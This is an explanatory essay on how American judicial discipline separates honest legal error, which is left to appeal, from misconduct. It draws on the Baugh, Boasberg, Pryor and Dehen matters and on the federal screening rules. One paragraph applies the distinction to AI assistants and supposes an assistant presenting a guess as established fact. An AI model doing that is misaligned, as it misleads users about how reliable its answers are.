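# Legal error and misconduct: where judicial discipline begins, and how to draw the same line for AI assistants

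## Why wrong rulings go to appeal and misconduct to a commission

Judges make mistakes about the law, the facts and the procedure of a case, and the ordinary remedy is an appeal. The losing side asks a higher court to review the ruling, and that court may reverse it, which changes the result, or vacate it, which cancels it and usually sends the case back for a new ruling. A mistake that a higher court can correct in this way is a legal error. Complaints about a judge's behaviour go instead to a conduct commission or equivalent body, which investigates them and then imposes discipline or recommends it to a court. American states and the federal judiciary have such bodies, along with codes of judicial conduct that set out how judges must behave. In 2013 a Montana judge passed a sentence that led to both an appeal and a conduct complaint.

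### One sentence, two proceedings

Stacey Rambold, a high-school teacher in Billings, pleaded guilty to sexual intercourse without consent with a 14-year-old student, who had died by suicide while the case was pending. The prosecutor asked for 20 years in prison with 10 suspended, and the defence asked for 15 years with all but 30 days suspended. Judge G. Todd Baugh imposed 15 years with all but 31 days suspended. From the bench, he said the girl was "older than her chronological age" and about as much in control of the situation as her teacher.

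The sentence was illegal because Montana law set a minimum of four years for this crime when the victim was under 16 and the offender at least three years older, and judges could not suspend the first two. Baugh relied on a different provision, which allows judges to suspend all but the first 30 days, but it applies only to offenders who qualify for an exception to the four-year minimum, and Rambold had conceded that he qualified for none. Baugh later acknowledged the mistake and scheduled a new sentencing, but the Montana Supreme Court stopped him because he had no authority to revise a sentence he had already issued. On the state's appeal, Justice Wheat (2014), writing for a unanimous court in *State v. Rambold*, vacated the sentence and sent the case to a different judge. The new judge gave Rambold 10 years in custody and suspended five more, according to the Associated Press' *Teacher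 gets 10 years in custody in student rape* (2014).

Montana's Judicial Standards Commission had meanwhile received hundreds of complaints about Baugh. Its five members are two district judges elected by their colleagues, a lawyer appointed by the supreme court, and two citizens from outside the legal profession appointed by the governor. The commission can admonish or reprimand a judge privately, but only the supreme court can impose heavier sanctions, from a public reprimand to removal. Baugh admitted that he had broken the rule requiring judges to promote public confidence in the courts, and the commission recommended a public censure, a formal declaration of misconduct. In *Inquiry Concerning Complaint of Judicial Standards Commission of the State of Montana* (2014), five justices of the Montana Supreme Court accepted the recommendation and added a 31-day suspension without pay. They did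 not explain the length, which equals the part of Rambold's sentence that Baugh had not suspended.

The censure did not lengthen Rambold's time in prison, and the appeal took one case away from Baugh but left him on the bench. Justice Laurie McKinnon, who dissented over the sanction, explained that an appeal corrects a ruling that has harmed a particular party, while discipline protects future litigants and the courts as an institution. This difference in purpose also explains who can start each process. The parties bring appeals, but under the federal complaint statute "any person" may file a complaint, including someone with no connection to the case, according to the Judicial Conference Committee on Judicial Conduct and Disability's *Digest of Authorities on the Judicial Conduct and Disability Act* (2024).

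Appeals and disciplinary cases also differ in what must be proved. To decide the appeal, the Montana court only had to compare the sentence Baugh imposed with the statute, without establishing anything about his character or intentions. The commission must have clear and convincing evidence, the usual standard in judicial discipline, and Baugh's own admission met it. This standard requires the alleged facts to be highly probable, which is more than the "more likely than not" of an ordinary civil suit and less than the proof beyond reasonable doubt of a criminal trial.

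In the similar federal system, the chief judge of a circuit screens each misconduct complaint, and a judicial council made up of judges can impose discipline. A recent dispute over deportations involved both routes. In March 2025 Judge James Boasberg temporarily barred the government from removing alleged gang members under the Alien Enemies Act. The government took the appeal route, and the Supreme Court vacated his orders in April. In November James Fitzpatrick, who did not claim any part in the litigation, filed a misconduct complaint about several of Boasberg's rulings and a remark at a closed meeting of judges. Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton dismissed it in the Judicial Council of the Sixth Circuit's *In re Complaint of Judicial Misconduct* (2025), writing that the council "is not a court" and has no power to reverse a ruling. On the same day he dismissed a separate complaint from the Justice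 Department, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge dismisses DOJ misconduct complaint against Boasberg* (2026).

The line is less clear in practice than these powers suggest. When the Montana majority listed what had damaged public confidence, it named Baugh's "unlawful sentence" alongside his remarks, as if the legal error were part of the misconduct. McKinnon faulted her colleagues for not addressing the distinction and pointed to a 1984 Colorado case. A judge named Lichtenstein had given a man who killed his wife a four-year suspended sentence, and had described her leaving him without warning as provocation. That sentence was also illegal, and the remarks caused a similar outcry. The Colorado Supreme Court sent the case back for resentencing but refused to reprimand the judge, because a statute had required him to put his reasons for leniency on the record and his remarks were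 a clumsy attempt to do so. Since both sentences were illegal, illegality alone cannot explain why only Baugh was disciplined. A better explanation is that his description of a child in control of the situation contradicted the law that a child under 16 cannot consent.

### Honest mistakes under the codes

Most state codes follow the American Bar Association's model code. Minnesota's version, in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Canon 2*, provides in Rule 2.2 that a judge "shall uphold and apply the law". Under the rule's third comment, "good-faith errors of fact or law" made by judges "do not violate this Rule". Without that comment, every reversal would imply a violation, since a judge who misapplies a statute has not applied the law. Good faith here depends on the judge's aim. The comment covers a judge who tries to apply the law and gets it wrong, but not one who acts in bad faith by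 using the power of the office for an improper purpose or knowingly exceeding it.

Rule 2.5 requires judges to perform their duties competently, and its first comment defines competence as the legal knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation reasonably necessary for the job. This rule can conflict with Rule 2.2 when a judge sincerely believes in a wrong reading of a statute because he never looked it up. His error is in good faith, but he may still have been incompetent. Rule 2.2's comment on good-faith errors doesn't clearly protect him, because it covers violations of "this Rule", and Rule 2.5 has no similar comment.

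If a commission applied the competence rule strictly, it could treat almost any legal error as a lack of knowledge, leaving little protection for honest mistakes. If it let that protection override the competence rule, a judge could go for years without learning the law and never risk discipline. The word "reasonably" allows a middle course by shifting the focus from whether the ruling was right to how the judge prepared. Conduct commissions seem to work roughly this way. Cynthia Gray, writing for the National Center for State Courts (2014), observed that legal error is not usually misconduct, and that commissions which find an exception tend to cite signs that the judge should have known better. Under the commentary to the federal code, which the committee's digest reproduces, even a violation should not always lead to discipline. That decision depends on factors such as seriousness, intent,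 pattern and effect.

### The reasons for keeping the two apart

American authorities most often cite judicial independence as the reason for leaving wrong rulings to appeal. In 1979, a Senate committee reporting on the bill that became the Judicial Conduct and Disability Act of 1980 wrote that federal judges should not face harassment for interpreting and applying the law, and that the complaint process was "not designed to assist the disgruntled litigant who is unhappy with the result".

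The Judicial Conference Committee on Judicial Conduct and Disability's *Memorandum of Decision* of January 2008 gives a fuller version of the argument. The committee reviews discipline for the Judicial Conference, the federal judiciary's policymaking body. A judicial council had privately reprimanded a district judge for repeatedly failing to give reasons for his decisions, and the complainant asked for a harsher sanction. The committee vacated the reprimand and sent the matter back because the council had not found willfulness, roughly a deliberate departure from the law. It reasoned that judges should decide according to their conscientious view of the law "without fear of provoking a misconduct investigation". If their decisions could lead to such an investigation, judges would begin to decide differently. The committee also explained that comparing a ruling with the law is not enough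 to show misconduct, and that judges need "breathing room". Legal standards are clear over large areas, but litigation often takes place at the borders of those areas, and every experienced judge knows of cases that justified a decision superficially at odds with precedent.

The committee supported this with judges' experience rather than data, so the size of the effect is unknown. The mechanism is plausible, and the Michigan Supreme Court gave an example in 1996, in a case that McKinnon also cited. A commission wanted to suspend a trial judge named Hocking for insensitive remarks he made while explaining a light sentence for rape. The court declined, partly because judges who risk discipline for each badly chosen phrase would stop explaining their sentences honestly. That would also hurt appeals, since a higher court can review a decision more easily when it knows the reasons. The argument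 protects only conscientious decisions, so it does not cover a judge who sold a ruling.

A second, weaker reason is to keep appeals orderly. The 2008 committee described adjudication as a "self-contained process" with its own statutes and rules, which a parallel misconduct case would disrupt. Two bodies might also reach opposite conclusions about one ruling. But according to the official commentary to the federal rules, as digested by the committee, the bar on complaints about the merits of rulings exists to protect independence, "not to protect or promote the appellate process". If orderly appeals were the main reason, people who cannot appeal because they were never parties could complain that a ruling was wrong, but they cannot. Conversely, a complaint that a judge secretly conferred with one side may go ahead even though an appeal could undo the resulting decision.

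Before new rules took effect in 2008, federal chief judges sometimes dismissed misconduct complaints on the ground that the complainant could appeal. In one Eighth Circuit matter of 2001, lawyers had complained of a judge's disparaging expressions and language at trial. The chief judge strongly criticised the behaviour but dismissed the complaint because the appeals court had affirmed the ruling. A committee under Justice Stephen Breyer later concluded that the dismissal was a mistake and that the behaviour deserved its own investigation. The orderly-appeals argument now mostly affects timing, since a chief judge may hold a complaint until the appeal is over. The remaining justification for keeping wrong rulings out of misconduct proceedings is judicial independence, and keeping them out leaves some wrong rulings with no remedy.

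Every judge also makes mistakes. Reversal is a normal part of a judge's career, and it often reflects disagreement among competent people. Four of the nine Supreme Court justices dissented at least in part from the order that vacated Boasberg's restraining orders, and Sutton relied on that division when he refused to infer bias from the reversal. A system that disciplined judges for losing on appeal would have disciplined Boasberg for a view that several justices shared. This reason for leaving errors to appeal is strongest when the legal question is hard, and much weaker for a mistake like Baugh's, where a statute governed the sentence and no exception applied. Even there, the defence had proposed nearly the same sentence, and the prosecutor did not formally object to it at the hearing.

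Last, the committee relied on judicial immunity, the doctrine that people cannot sue judges for damages over their judicial acts. Its modern foundation is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Pierson v. Ray* (1967), which Nahmod (2025), in *An Updated Section 1983 Primer (9)*, still treats as seminal. In 1961 police in Jackson, Mississippi, arrested a group of Black and white clergymen who had entered a whites-only waiting room at a bus terminal. A local judge convicted them and gave each the maximum sentence of four months in jail and a $200 fine. On appeal, one of the clergymen won a directed verdict at a new trial, and the city dropped the other cases. The clergymen then sued the judge under an 1871 civil-rights statute and lost. Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote that a judge's errors "may be corrected on appeal", and that a judge who had to fear lawsuits from unsatisfied litigants would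 decide under intimidation.

The 2008 committee called this principle "fully applicable" to misconduct proceedings, which cannot be right as it stands. Judges are immune from suit even when the plaintiff accuses them of malice or corruption, which discipline exists in large part to address. If the whole doctrine carried over, a commission could not discipline a judge who took a bribe for a ruling. The worry behind the doctrine, that fear of personal consequences will distort decisions, does carry over. The difference in scope makes sense because injured parties cannot sue a corrupt judge, so some other body has to be able to act.

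*Stump v. Sparkman* (1978) showed how serious the harm covered by judicial immunity can be. Justice White held a judge immune for informally approving a petition to sterilize someone, despite what the decision's official summary called the approval's "tragic consequences". Warren's assurance that higher courts can correct a judge's errors is true of prison terms and money judgments that nobody has yet carried out, but much less true of harm already done, such as a sterilization, which no appeal can reverse.

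AI assistants raise a similar problem. They can give wrong answers, and their developers also publish rules for their behaviour, such as being honest and even-handed. A user who receives a wrong figure wants it corrected, but the error alone does not show whether the assistant broke one of those rules, for instance by presenting a guess as established fact. Some of the reasons above do not apply, since an assistant holds no office whose independence needs protecting and no higher court reviews its answers. Still, an assistant will make mistakes however well its developer builds it, and a developer who counted every mistake as a breach could not tell a gap in knowledge from a fault in behaviour. Anyone reviewing a wrong answer therefore needs a way to tell which of the two it reflects.

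## Whether a complaint attacks the ruling or the way it was reached

Federal chief judges have to separate mistakes from misconduct at the start of a disciplinary case, when they decide whether a complaint deserves an investigation. *Implementation of the Judicial Conduct and Disability Act of 1980* (Breyer, Barker and colleagues, 2006), a study of this screening by Justice Stephen Breyer's committee for the Chief Justice, reports a little over 700 complaints a year. Prisoners and litigants filed almost all of them. Chief judges dismissed almost all complaints, and 88 percent of the reasons they gave were that a complaint concerned the merits of a case or was unsubstantiated.

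### The screening steps

The Judicial Conduct and Disability Act lets a chief judge dismiss any complaint that is "directly related to the merits" of a judge's decision, including a decision about procedure (28 U.S.C. § 352(b)(1)(A)(ii)). Under Rule 4(b)(1) of the Judicial Conference of the United States' *Rules for Judicial-Conduct and Judicial-Disability Proceedings* (2019), an allegation that disputes whether a ruling was correct is merits-related and falls outside the definition of misconduct.

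Under Rule 11, the chief judge of the circuit reads the complaint and may make a limited inquiry, which can include questioning the complainant, the judge or witnesses and reading transcripts, but may not decide anything that is reasonably in dispute. The chief judge can then dismiss the complaint, or close it because the judge has voluntarily corrected the problem or because an event such as a resignation has made action unnecessary. Otherwise a special committee of judges investigates and reports to the judicial council, which can impose discipline. The complainant can ask the council to review a dismissal.

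Rule 11(c) lists seven grounds for dismissal, four of which come up in the cases below:

- The conduct, even if it happened, did not harm the effective and prompt running of the courts, which is the statutory test of misconduct (ground A).
- The complaint is merits-related (ground B).
- The complaint is frivolous (ground C).
- The allegations lack enough evidence to raise an inference of misconduct (ground D).

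A merits-related allegation fails even if the complainant could prove that the ruling was wrong, so a chief judge who dismisses it is not endorsing the ruling. When an allegation fails for lack of evidence, the alleged conduct might well be misconduct if it had happened. The rule lets chief judges dismiss a complaint "in whole or in part", so different allegations in one complaint can fail on different grounds.

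### What "without more" means

Under the official commentary to Rule 4, an allegation that questions the correctness of a ruling "without more" is merits-related. A complaint that alleges only that the judge ruled wrongly therefore fails, however bad the error. The "more" is an allegation about how the judge reached the ruling. The commentary's main example is an allegation that a judge conspired with a prosecutor to make a particular ruling. This relates to a ruling in the everyday sense, but the alleged wrong is the conspiracy.

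A useful check is to assume the ruling was legally correct and ask whether any complaint remains. A complaint that the judge colluded with a prosecutor would remain, because collusion is wrong even if the law required the same ruling, but a complaint that the judge merely misread a statute would not.

The examples below come from the commentary, except the deliberate refusal to recuse, which comes from the Breyer committee's report. Judges recuse themselves when they step aside from a case because of a conflict of interest or a reasonable doubt about their impartiality.

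| Merits-related | Not merits-related |
|---|---|
| The judge wrongly ruled for the prosecution | The judge conspired with the prosecutor to make the ruling |
| The judge wrongly ruled against the complainant | The judge ruled that way because of the complainant's race, or out of personal dislike |
| The judge should have recused | The judge knew he should recuse and stayed on for an illicit purpose |
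| The judge called a claim "frivolous" in an opinion | The judge used an inappropriate term for a class of people |
| The judge took too long over one case | The judge is habitually late in many unrelated cases, or delayed one case for an improper motive |

An allegation does not need evidence to count as an attack on the way a ruling was reached. Breyer and colleagues wrote that a claim of conspiracy or ethnic bias is not merits-related "however unsupported." Most such claims still fail, but they should fail for lack of evidence. The distinction matters because a complainant whose claim is dismissed as merits-related learns that the subject is off limits, while one whose claim is dismissed for lack of evidence can come back with some. Under Rule 11(c)(2), a chief judge may not reject a complaint solely because it repeats old allegations if it also contains material new information and does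 not amount to harassment.

Whether a failure to recuse is misconduct can depend on what the judge knew. Deciding whether to step aside is a ruling like any other, and a party who disagrees can file a motion and then appeal. The Breyer committee considered a failure to recuse a matter for discipline only when the judge knew he should recuse and "deliberately failed to do so for illicit purposes". The digest of the Judicial Conference Committee on Judicial Conduct and Disability includes two 2006 decisions on this question. In the Second Circuit, a judge had sat in a case without remembering an earlier, limited involvement with the defendant, and the judicial council dismissed the complaint because an innocent and reasonable lapse of memory is not misconduct. In the First Circuit, a judge had withdrawn promptly on learning of a financial interest, so there was no basis for finding a knowing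 violation.

Complaints about a judge's harsh language get a special test because judges need freedom in deciding what to write. If the words were relevant to the case, as "frivolous" is when a judge rejects a claim, the chief judge presumes that the complaint is merits-related. Only evidence from outside the ruling can overcome that presumption. According to the Breyer committee, if the words do not seem relevant on their face, the chief judge has to look further, ordinarily by asking the judge for an explanation. The judge may have a good one, so an apparently irrelevant remark does not lead straight to discipline.

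Judge Baugh's remark about the teenage victim's control of the situation would be hard to classify under this test. He made it in connection with the sentence, which suggests it was relevant, but it contradicted the law on consent.

The exclusion also covers decisions other than judgments in lawsuits, such as a judge's refusal to approve a payment voucher under the Criminal Justice Act or a chief judge's dismissal of an earlier misconduct complaint. Someone who thinks a chief judge wrongly dismissed a complaint therefore cannot file a new one against the chief judge on that basis alone, and has to petition the judicial council instead.

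### Why an available appeal rarely matters

The exclusion is meant to protect judicial independence, not the appeals system, so the commentary describes the existence of an appeal as "usually irrelevant" to whether an allegation is merits-related.

A Ninth Circuit case from 2005 shows the danger of treating an appeal as a substitute for discipline. The judicial council decided that a judge's misconduct in a bankruptcy matter had already been adequately corrected, partly because the appeals court had found an abuse of discretion and partly because the judge had transferred the case to a colleague. A dissenting member objected that reversing a judgment "does not undo the misconduct" behind it, and gave the example of a judgment bought with a bribe. The current rules are closer to the dissent. Corrective action can end a complaint only if the judge takes it voluntarily, so a reversal imposed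 by an appeals court is not enough.

### Splitting a complaint

Many complainants object both to a ruling and to the motive behind it. Rule 4(b)(1) excludes such a complaint only "to the extent that it calls into question the merits", so the chief judge still tests the allegation about motive against the evidence.

Chief Judge William Pryor of the Eleventh Circuit split a complaint this way in a 2026 order, *Judicial Complaint No. 11-26-90094*. The complainant, a lawyer, had filed a brief opposing summary judgment, which decides a case without a trial. The other side replied that most of the cases in the brief did not exist, did not support her points or did not contain the quotations attributed to them. She told the district judge that she had not prepared the brief, that her daughter might have used artificial intelligence to write it, and that she had uploaded the wrong version. The judge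 found that the corrected version also cited at least one case for something it did not support.

He held that she had violated Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which requires lawyers to check what they file and is separate from the conduct rule of the same number. He ordered her to notify her existing clients and to file a copy of his order in all her pending and future cases in that court for five years. He also refused to recuse himself and gave judgment against her clients.

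In her misconduct complaint, the lawyer objected to the judge's sceptical questioning, the sanctions proceedings, his referral of the matter to the state bar, his refusal to recuse himself and the final judgment. She also alleged that he had said from the bench that he would contact a "friend" on the bar's disciplinary committee, and had later confirmed doing so.

Pryor dismissed the allegations about the substance of the judge's findings, rulings and other official actions as merits-related. He also cited the canon that tells judges to take appropriate action when they have reliable information that a lawyer has probably broken professional rules. The remaining claims, of bias, improper motive and improper private communications, were not merits-related, so Pryor considered the evidence and found too little to raise an inference of misconduct. The transcripts showed that the judge had not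 mentioned a friend or any particular person at the bar.

The transcripts were strong evidence about the alleged remark because the lawyer said the judge made it in open court. They were weaker evidence about whether the judge had contacted anyone, and Pryor did not separately discuss the lawyer's claim that the judge had confirmed the contact. Pryor did not go through the allegations one by one, so it is unclear whether he treated the judge's sceptical questioning as part of the merits or as possible misconduct. A judge deciding on sanctions has to assess a lawyer's credibility, which suggests that the questioning belongs to the merits, but the commentary treats demonstrably egregious and hostile treatment of lawyers as a matter for discipline.

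### The complaint against Judge Boasberg

The Justice Department's complaint against Judge James Boasberg also cited both his rulings and a remark he allegedly made on March 11, 2025, four days before the deportation lawsuit began. Boasberg was at a meeting of the Judicial Conference, which brings together the Chief Justice, the chief judges of the circuits and other judges. According to the department, he pressed an unsolicited discussion of the risk that the administration would ignore court rulings and cause a "constitutional crisis". It argued that he then ruled against the government because he believed this.

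According to the ABA Journal's *Bondi files ethics complaint against federal judge*, Chad Mizelle, chief of staff to the attorney general, filed the complaint on July 29, 2025. He asked for an investigation by a special committee and for a different judge in the deportation case. If the committee substantiated the complaint, he also wanted discipline that could include a public reprimand. He wanted any finding of willful misconduct sent to the Judicial Conference for possible impeachment recommendations.

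The chief judge of Boasberg's circuit asked Chief Justice John Roberts to transfer the complaint to another circuit because that circuit was hearing appeals from the same litigation. Roberts sent it to the Sixth Circuit, where Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton dismissed it on December 19, 2025 (Judicial Council of the Sixth Circuit, *In re Complaint of Judicial Misconduct*, No. 06-25-90173). The order became public only at the start of February 2026, as AP reported in *Misconduct complaint dismissed against judge who handled El Salvador prison deportation case*.

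Sutton did not apply the merits exclusion to the remark, since a comment at a meeting is not a ruling. He first found too little evidence that Boasberg had made it. The department had cited Attachment A as its source but had not included it. The D.C. Circuit pointed this out and warned that it would consider the complaint as submitted unless the department sent the attachment, but the department still did not send it. The complaint therefore had no source showing what Boasberg had said, whether he was answering a question, or whether the concerns were his own. The department also mentioned a Fox News clip, but the clip repeated the allegation without identifying a source.

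Sutton then found that the remark would not have been misconduct even if Boasberg had made it. The conference exists partly so that leading judges can talk candidly about the administration of the courts, and Roberts had himself raised general concerns about respect for court orders in his 2024 year-end report. The department also relied on the canon against public comment on the merits of a pending or impending case. But the meeting was closed, the alleged remark did not refer to a case, and nobody had yet filed the lawsuit. Vladeck, a law professor, had made several of the same points in *DOJ's (Ridiculous) Misconduct Complaint Against Chief Judge Boasberg* when the department filed its complaint. He added that even a baseless complaint from the Justice Department might make other judges reluctant to criticise the government.

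Sutton considered the allegations about the litigation merits-related. The department accused Boasberg of exercising jurisdiction in defiance of the Supreme Court, mistreating the government's lawyers and making other errors. Sutton acknowledged that a refusal to follow the law can be misconduct in extreme cases, but only with clear and convincing evidence of willfulness. The department had described Boasberg as "undeterred" by the Supreme Court's decision against him. Sutton replied that a judge who rules on different circumstances after such a decision is not necessarily indifferent to the law.

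The department's claim of bias connected the remark to the rulings by alleging that Boasberg had predicted the administration would break the law and then acted on that prediction. As proof, the department cited deadlines of less than 48 hours, threats of criminal contempt, an emergency hearing on whether the government had complied with his order, and the extension of that order to a nationwide class before the government could file its first substantive brief. Sutton dismissed this claim as merits-related too. He wrote that a party that suspects bias can move for recusal and appeal if the judge refuses, and that the Supreme Court has held that rulings alone "almost never" justify a finding of bias.

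This is the least convincing part of the order. The commentary does not treat a claim that a judge ruled because of personal dislike as merits-related, and a claim that he ruled because of a fixed belief about one party is very similar. The possibility of an appeal also should not have counted for much. Under the Breyer committee's approach, the bias claim would have been dismissed for lack of evidence.

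Sutton had some support in practice. In a 2009 Third Circuit matter, a complainant claimed "clear bias" based only on disagreement with the rulings, and the chief judge also dismissed the claim as merits-related. Without proof of the remark, the department's only evidence of bias was the rulings themselves, and Sutton could hardly weigh that evidence without deciding whether the rulings were sound. The complaint would have failed on either ground.

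Sutton also explained that he could not give the department a new judge for its case. Judicial councils can stop a judge who has committed misconduct from hearing cases, but they have no authority to reassign a particular case.

The Justice Department (2026) later announced a similar complaint in Minnesota, on September 30, 2026, accusing Chief Judge Patrick Schiltz, Judge John Tunheim and other, unnamed district judges of making improper comments to the *New York Times*. Schiltz had told the newspaper that the government's failure to obey orders during an immigration operation had brought his courthouse to a "near standstill".

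In Democracy Defenders Fund's *Statement of Former Judges on the September 30, 2026 Judicial Misconduct Complaint* (2026), 174 former judges asked the Eighth Circuit's chief judge to dismiss the complaint. They argued that the comments were about how the court operates, not the merits of any pending case. They also said the department was attacking the merits by disputing the court's habeas rulings, which decide whether a detention is lawful. The judges accused in the complaint spoke publicly, so they cannot rely on the privacy that helped Boasberg. Much will depend on whether their comments addressed the merits of a case still before them.

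### When the complainant cannot get the evidence

*The Upshot Of The Wynn and Boasberg Complaints*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, criticised Sutton's approach. It argued that complainants have to show an improper motive but cannot obtain evidence of what happened in private, and that chief judges will not obtain it for them. Sutton had probably attended the March meeting himself, and if not, he could have asked someone who had.

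The contributor saw the same problem in a complaint against Judge James Wynn of the Fourth Circuit. Wynn had announced that he would take senior status, a form of semi-retirement, but changed his mind after Donald Trump won the 2024 election. The chief judge handling the complaint dismissed it without asking Wynn why. She wrote that whether the election had influenced him was "a factual issue I need not resolve".

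The rules help complainants more than this criticism implies. Under the Breyer committee's standards, on which the Judicial Conference based much of its rules, a complainant generally only needs to point to a transcript or a witness, and the chief judge then has to check it. If the accused judge is the only practicable source, the chief judge should question that judge. If the judge denies the allegation and it is only the complainant's word against the judge's, a special committee has to investigate unless the allegation is incredible on its face.

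These standards also support Sutton's critics on one point. The people at the March meeting were identifiable witnesses, and he did not mention questioning any of them. Questioning them would have strengthened his finding that there was too little evidence. But the standards require an inquiry only when the complaint doesn't fail on another ground, and Sutton had also found that the remark would not be misconduct even if Boasberg had made it. The department had also cited a document and then failed to produce it when the court asked.

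Sutton also wrote, in his Judicial Council of the Sixth Circuit order on James Fitzpatrick's parallel complaint, that the only evidence contradicted the complaint's central theory. That evidence was a news article quoting an anonymous source, who said Boasberg had passed on "his colleagues' concerns", not his own.

Sutton dismissed three complaints about Boasberg in all, and only Fitzpatrick's went to the judicial council for review, according to *FTC Praises Dismissal of Complaints Against Chief Judge Boasberg* (Marotta, 2026), a statement from the court-reform group Fix the Court. The Center to Advance Security in America, which brought the petition, argued that complainants need only make allegations that an investigation could establish, and that the judiciary's rules cannot demand more than the statute does. But the statute separately allows dismissal when a complaint lacks "sufficient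 evidence to raise an inference that misconduct has occurred", so the evidence requirement did not originate in the rules.

The center's objection to the "clear and convincing" standard was stronger. The Judicial Conference committee adopted that standard in 2008 for claims that a judge had not followed prevailing law, and it does not automatically apply to claims about a remark or a private meeting. If a complainant credibly alleged that a judge had promised one side a ruling in a private meeting, the chief judge could not dismiss the allegation as harmless or merits-related, and would have to question the people who were there.

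## Whether the law was clear enough to be disobeyed

Some complaints that pass screening are still about a ruling, because a judge who knowingly defies the law usually does it by ruling. A conduct commission must then distinguish defiance from error, and several states start with how clear the law was rather than what the judge was thinking. Law is clear and determined when it is so settled that a judge could not reasonably misread it. If competent judges could read a statute in two ways, a judge who chooses the reading later rejected on appeal has not defied the law.

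Minnesota has written this into the rules of its Board on Judicial Standards, the state's judicial conduct commission. Rule 4(c) (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, *Rule 4. Grounds for Discipline or Other Action*) bars the board from acting against a judge for finding facts, reaching a legal conclusion or applying the law "as understood by the judge". The exception is an error that is contrary to clear and determined law and is also egregious, made in bad faith or part of a pattern or practice. All other claims of error go to appeal.

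The rule joins its conditions with "and", so a ruling on an unsettled question is not misconduct even if it is badly wrong, and a single honest mistake about settled law is not misconduct either. Judge Baugh's illegal sentence in Montana would have met the condition that the law be clear, but under Rule 4(c) a commission would still have had to prove one of the three aggravating factors.

The rule binds only the board. The Minnesota Supreme Court, which imposes the heavier sanctions, did not decide when a wrong ruling becomes misconduct until September 22, 2025, when it adopted the same two conditions in *Inquiry into the Conduct of the Honorable John P. Dehen*.

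### How other states word the test

New Jersey's test is the closest to Minnesota's. The New Jersey Supreme Court reprimanded a part-time municipal judge, Louis DiLeo, who had tried two brothers with no defence lawyer or prosecutor present (*In the Matter of Louis M.J. DiLeo*, 2014). The court took an objective standard from Maine, based on what a reasonably prudent and competent judge would think of the conduct, and added both conditions from Minnesota's rule. DiLeo had asked the court to use California's approach instead, because nothing in the record suggested he had acted in bad faith. *When does legal error become a judicial ethics violation?* (Halgren, 2024), by a retired California judge, describes that approach as "legal error plus".

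The Texas wording below comes from two disciplinary decisions that the Minnesota court cited for their definitions. The Kentucky and New York wording comes from cases that the National Center for State Courts collected.

| State | What turns an error into misconduct | Is clear law a separate condition? |
|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | The error is "obviously and seriously wrong in all circumstances", and is egregious, in bad faith or part of a pattern | Yes: there must be "no confusion or question" about what the law means |
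| Texas | Bad faith: using the office for a purpose the judge "knew or should have known" was illegitimate. Egregious: extremely bad, flagrant or shocking | These definitions cover only the aggravating factors |
| Kentucky | The ruling shows "a bias or preconception or a predetermined view" | No, but the court asked what the judge should have known |
| California | Something beyond the error itself, such as bad faith or bias | Not in this formula |
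| New York | The judge persists after being "on notice" of the error | No, but notice has a similar effect |

Minnesota and New Jersey thus make clear law a separate condition. Elsewhere, it can still matter as evidence. The Kentucky Supreme Court, for example, found that a family-court judge named Gormley had gone beyond legal error in a contempt ruling. In doing so, it pointed out that family judges in the state have law degrees, at least eight years of practice and a subscription for online legal research, and that most have a lawyer on staff. Unless the law was settled, those qualifications and resources don't show that a judge should have known it.

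The two kinds of test will therefore give the same result in most cases. They are more likely to give different results when the law is unsettled and the judge's motives look bad, as in part of the Minnesota case.

### Two writs for a court reporter

John Dehen won election as a district judge in Anoka County, Minnesota, in 2010. The Minnesota Board on Judicial Standards filed a complaint against him in spring 2024 and expanded it in July to cover three unrelated matters. A three-member panel appointed by the supreme court heard evidence in September and reported on January 2, 2025, according to the timeline in the board's *Inquiry into the Conduct of the Honorable John P. Dehen* (2025).

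The most serious matter began with a pay dispute. Dehen thought his court reporter, whom the Minnesota Supreme Court calls L.S., earned too little. The union contract set pay in eleven steps, and she was on step 2. Another reporter in the county had resigned and been rehired at step 11, so in September 2023 L.S. resigned too, with Dehen's support, and applied for her old job. The district's court administrator, Sarah Lindahl-Pfieffer, told Dehen she could not raise L.S.'s salary. She also sent him a 2022 decision in which an arbitrator found that judges have no authority under the contract to set their reporters' pay.

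On September 20 Dehen opened a case in his own court, assigned it to himself and issued a writ of mandamus, an order that compels an official to carry out a duty. The writ directed Lindahl-Pfieffer to employ L.S. at step 11 immediately. It was a peremptory writ, which gives the recipient no chance to respond first. The court of appeals vacated the writ on October 24. It held that judges have no inherent power to set a salary when a statute and an established procedure already cover it, and that peremptory writs are for rare cases in which the facts are beyond dispute.

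A week later Dehen issued another writ, for step 6, the midpoint of the scale. He called it an alternative writ, which lets the recipient explain why she should not have to comply, but he also demanded that L.S. start work at once. He filed nine single-spaced pages of factual claims with the writ and suggested that he might accept them as true without proof. He scheduled the hearing before himself, two days away. When court staff asked about assigning a different judge, he told them it was unnecessary. The court of appeals vacated this writ too and said he had a conflict of interest.

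Dehen relied on the principle in Rule 4(c). He argued that the law on a judge's power to set a reporter's salary was unclear and that he had reached his view of it in good faith. The supreme court did not have to settle that question, because the panel had based its findings on two other errors. Dehen had decided a dispute in which he was the interested party and had denied the administrator a meaningful chance to respond.

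The law on conflicts was clear before Dehen signed anything. He had cited *Lyon County*, a 1976 decision of the same supreme court, for his inherent power over court staff. But *Lyon County* requires a full hearing before an "impartial and disinterested" court when judges claim that power, so a judge who claims it cannot also decide the claim. Dehen testified that he thought the conflict rules did not apply to a judge using inherent authority, but he cited nothing for this. He also argued that if the conflict had been obvious, the court of appeals would have mentioned it the first time. The justices replied that an appeals court decides only what it needs to, and that the October decision had described many of the administrator's other arguments as having merit. Dehen did not argue that the law was unclear on the administrator's right to respond.

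For the other half of the test, the court assumed that Dehen's own definition of egregious error, the Texas definition, was correct and concluded that his error met it. The rule that nobody may judge his own case is a "bedrock" principle, and the authority he cited for departing from it confirmed that he was wrong. The court accepted that he sincerely believed L.S. was being treated unfairly, but that belief did not entitle him to decide the dispute over her pay.

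The analysis depends on separating the legal questions within a single act. Dehen's claim about salaries may have been arguable at first, but he had no arguable basis for claiming he could rule on it himself. A commission that asked only whether the law behind the writ was clear might have stopped at the salary question and excused him.

### Five guardianship petitions

In 2022 Minnesota's legislature created a guardianship, in chapter 257D of the state's statutes, for unmarried people aged 18 to 21 who may be eligible for "special immigrant" status. Federal law offers this status, which can lead to permanent residence, to some young immigrants whose parents abused, neglected or abandoned them. State courts cannot grant the status, but their findings allow a young person to apply for it.

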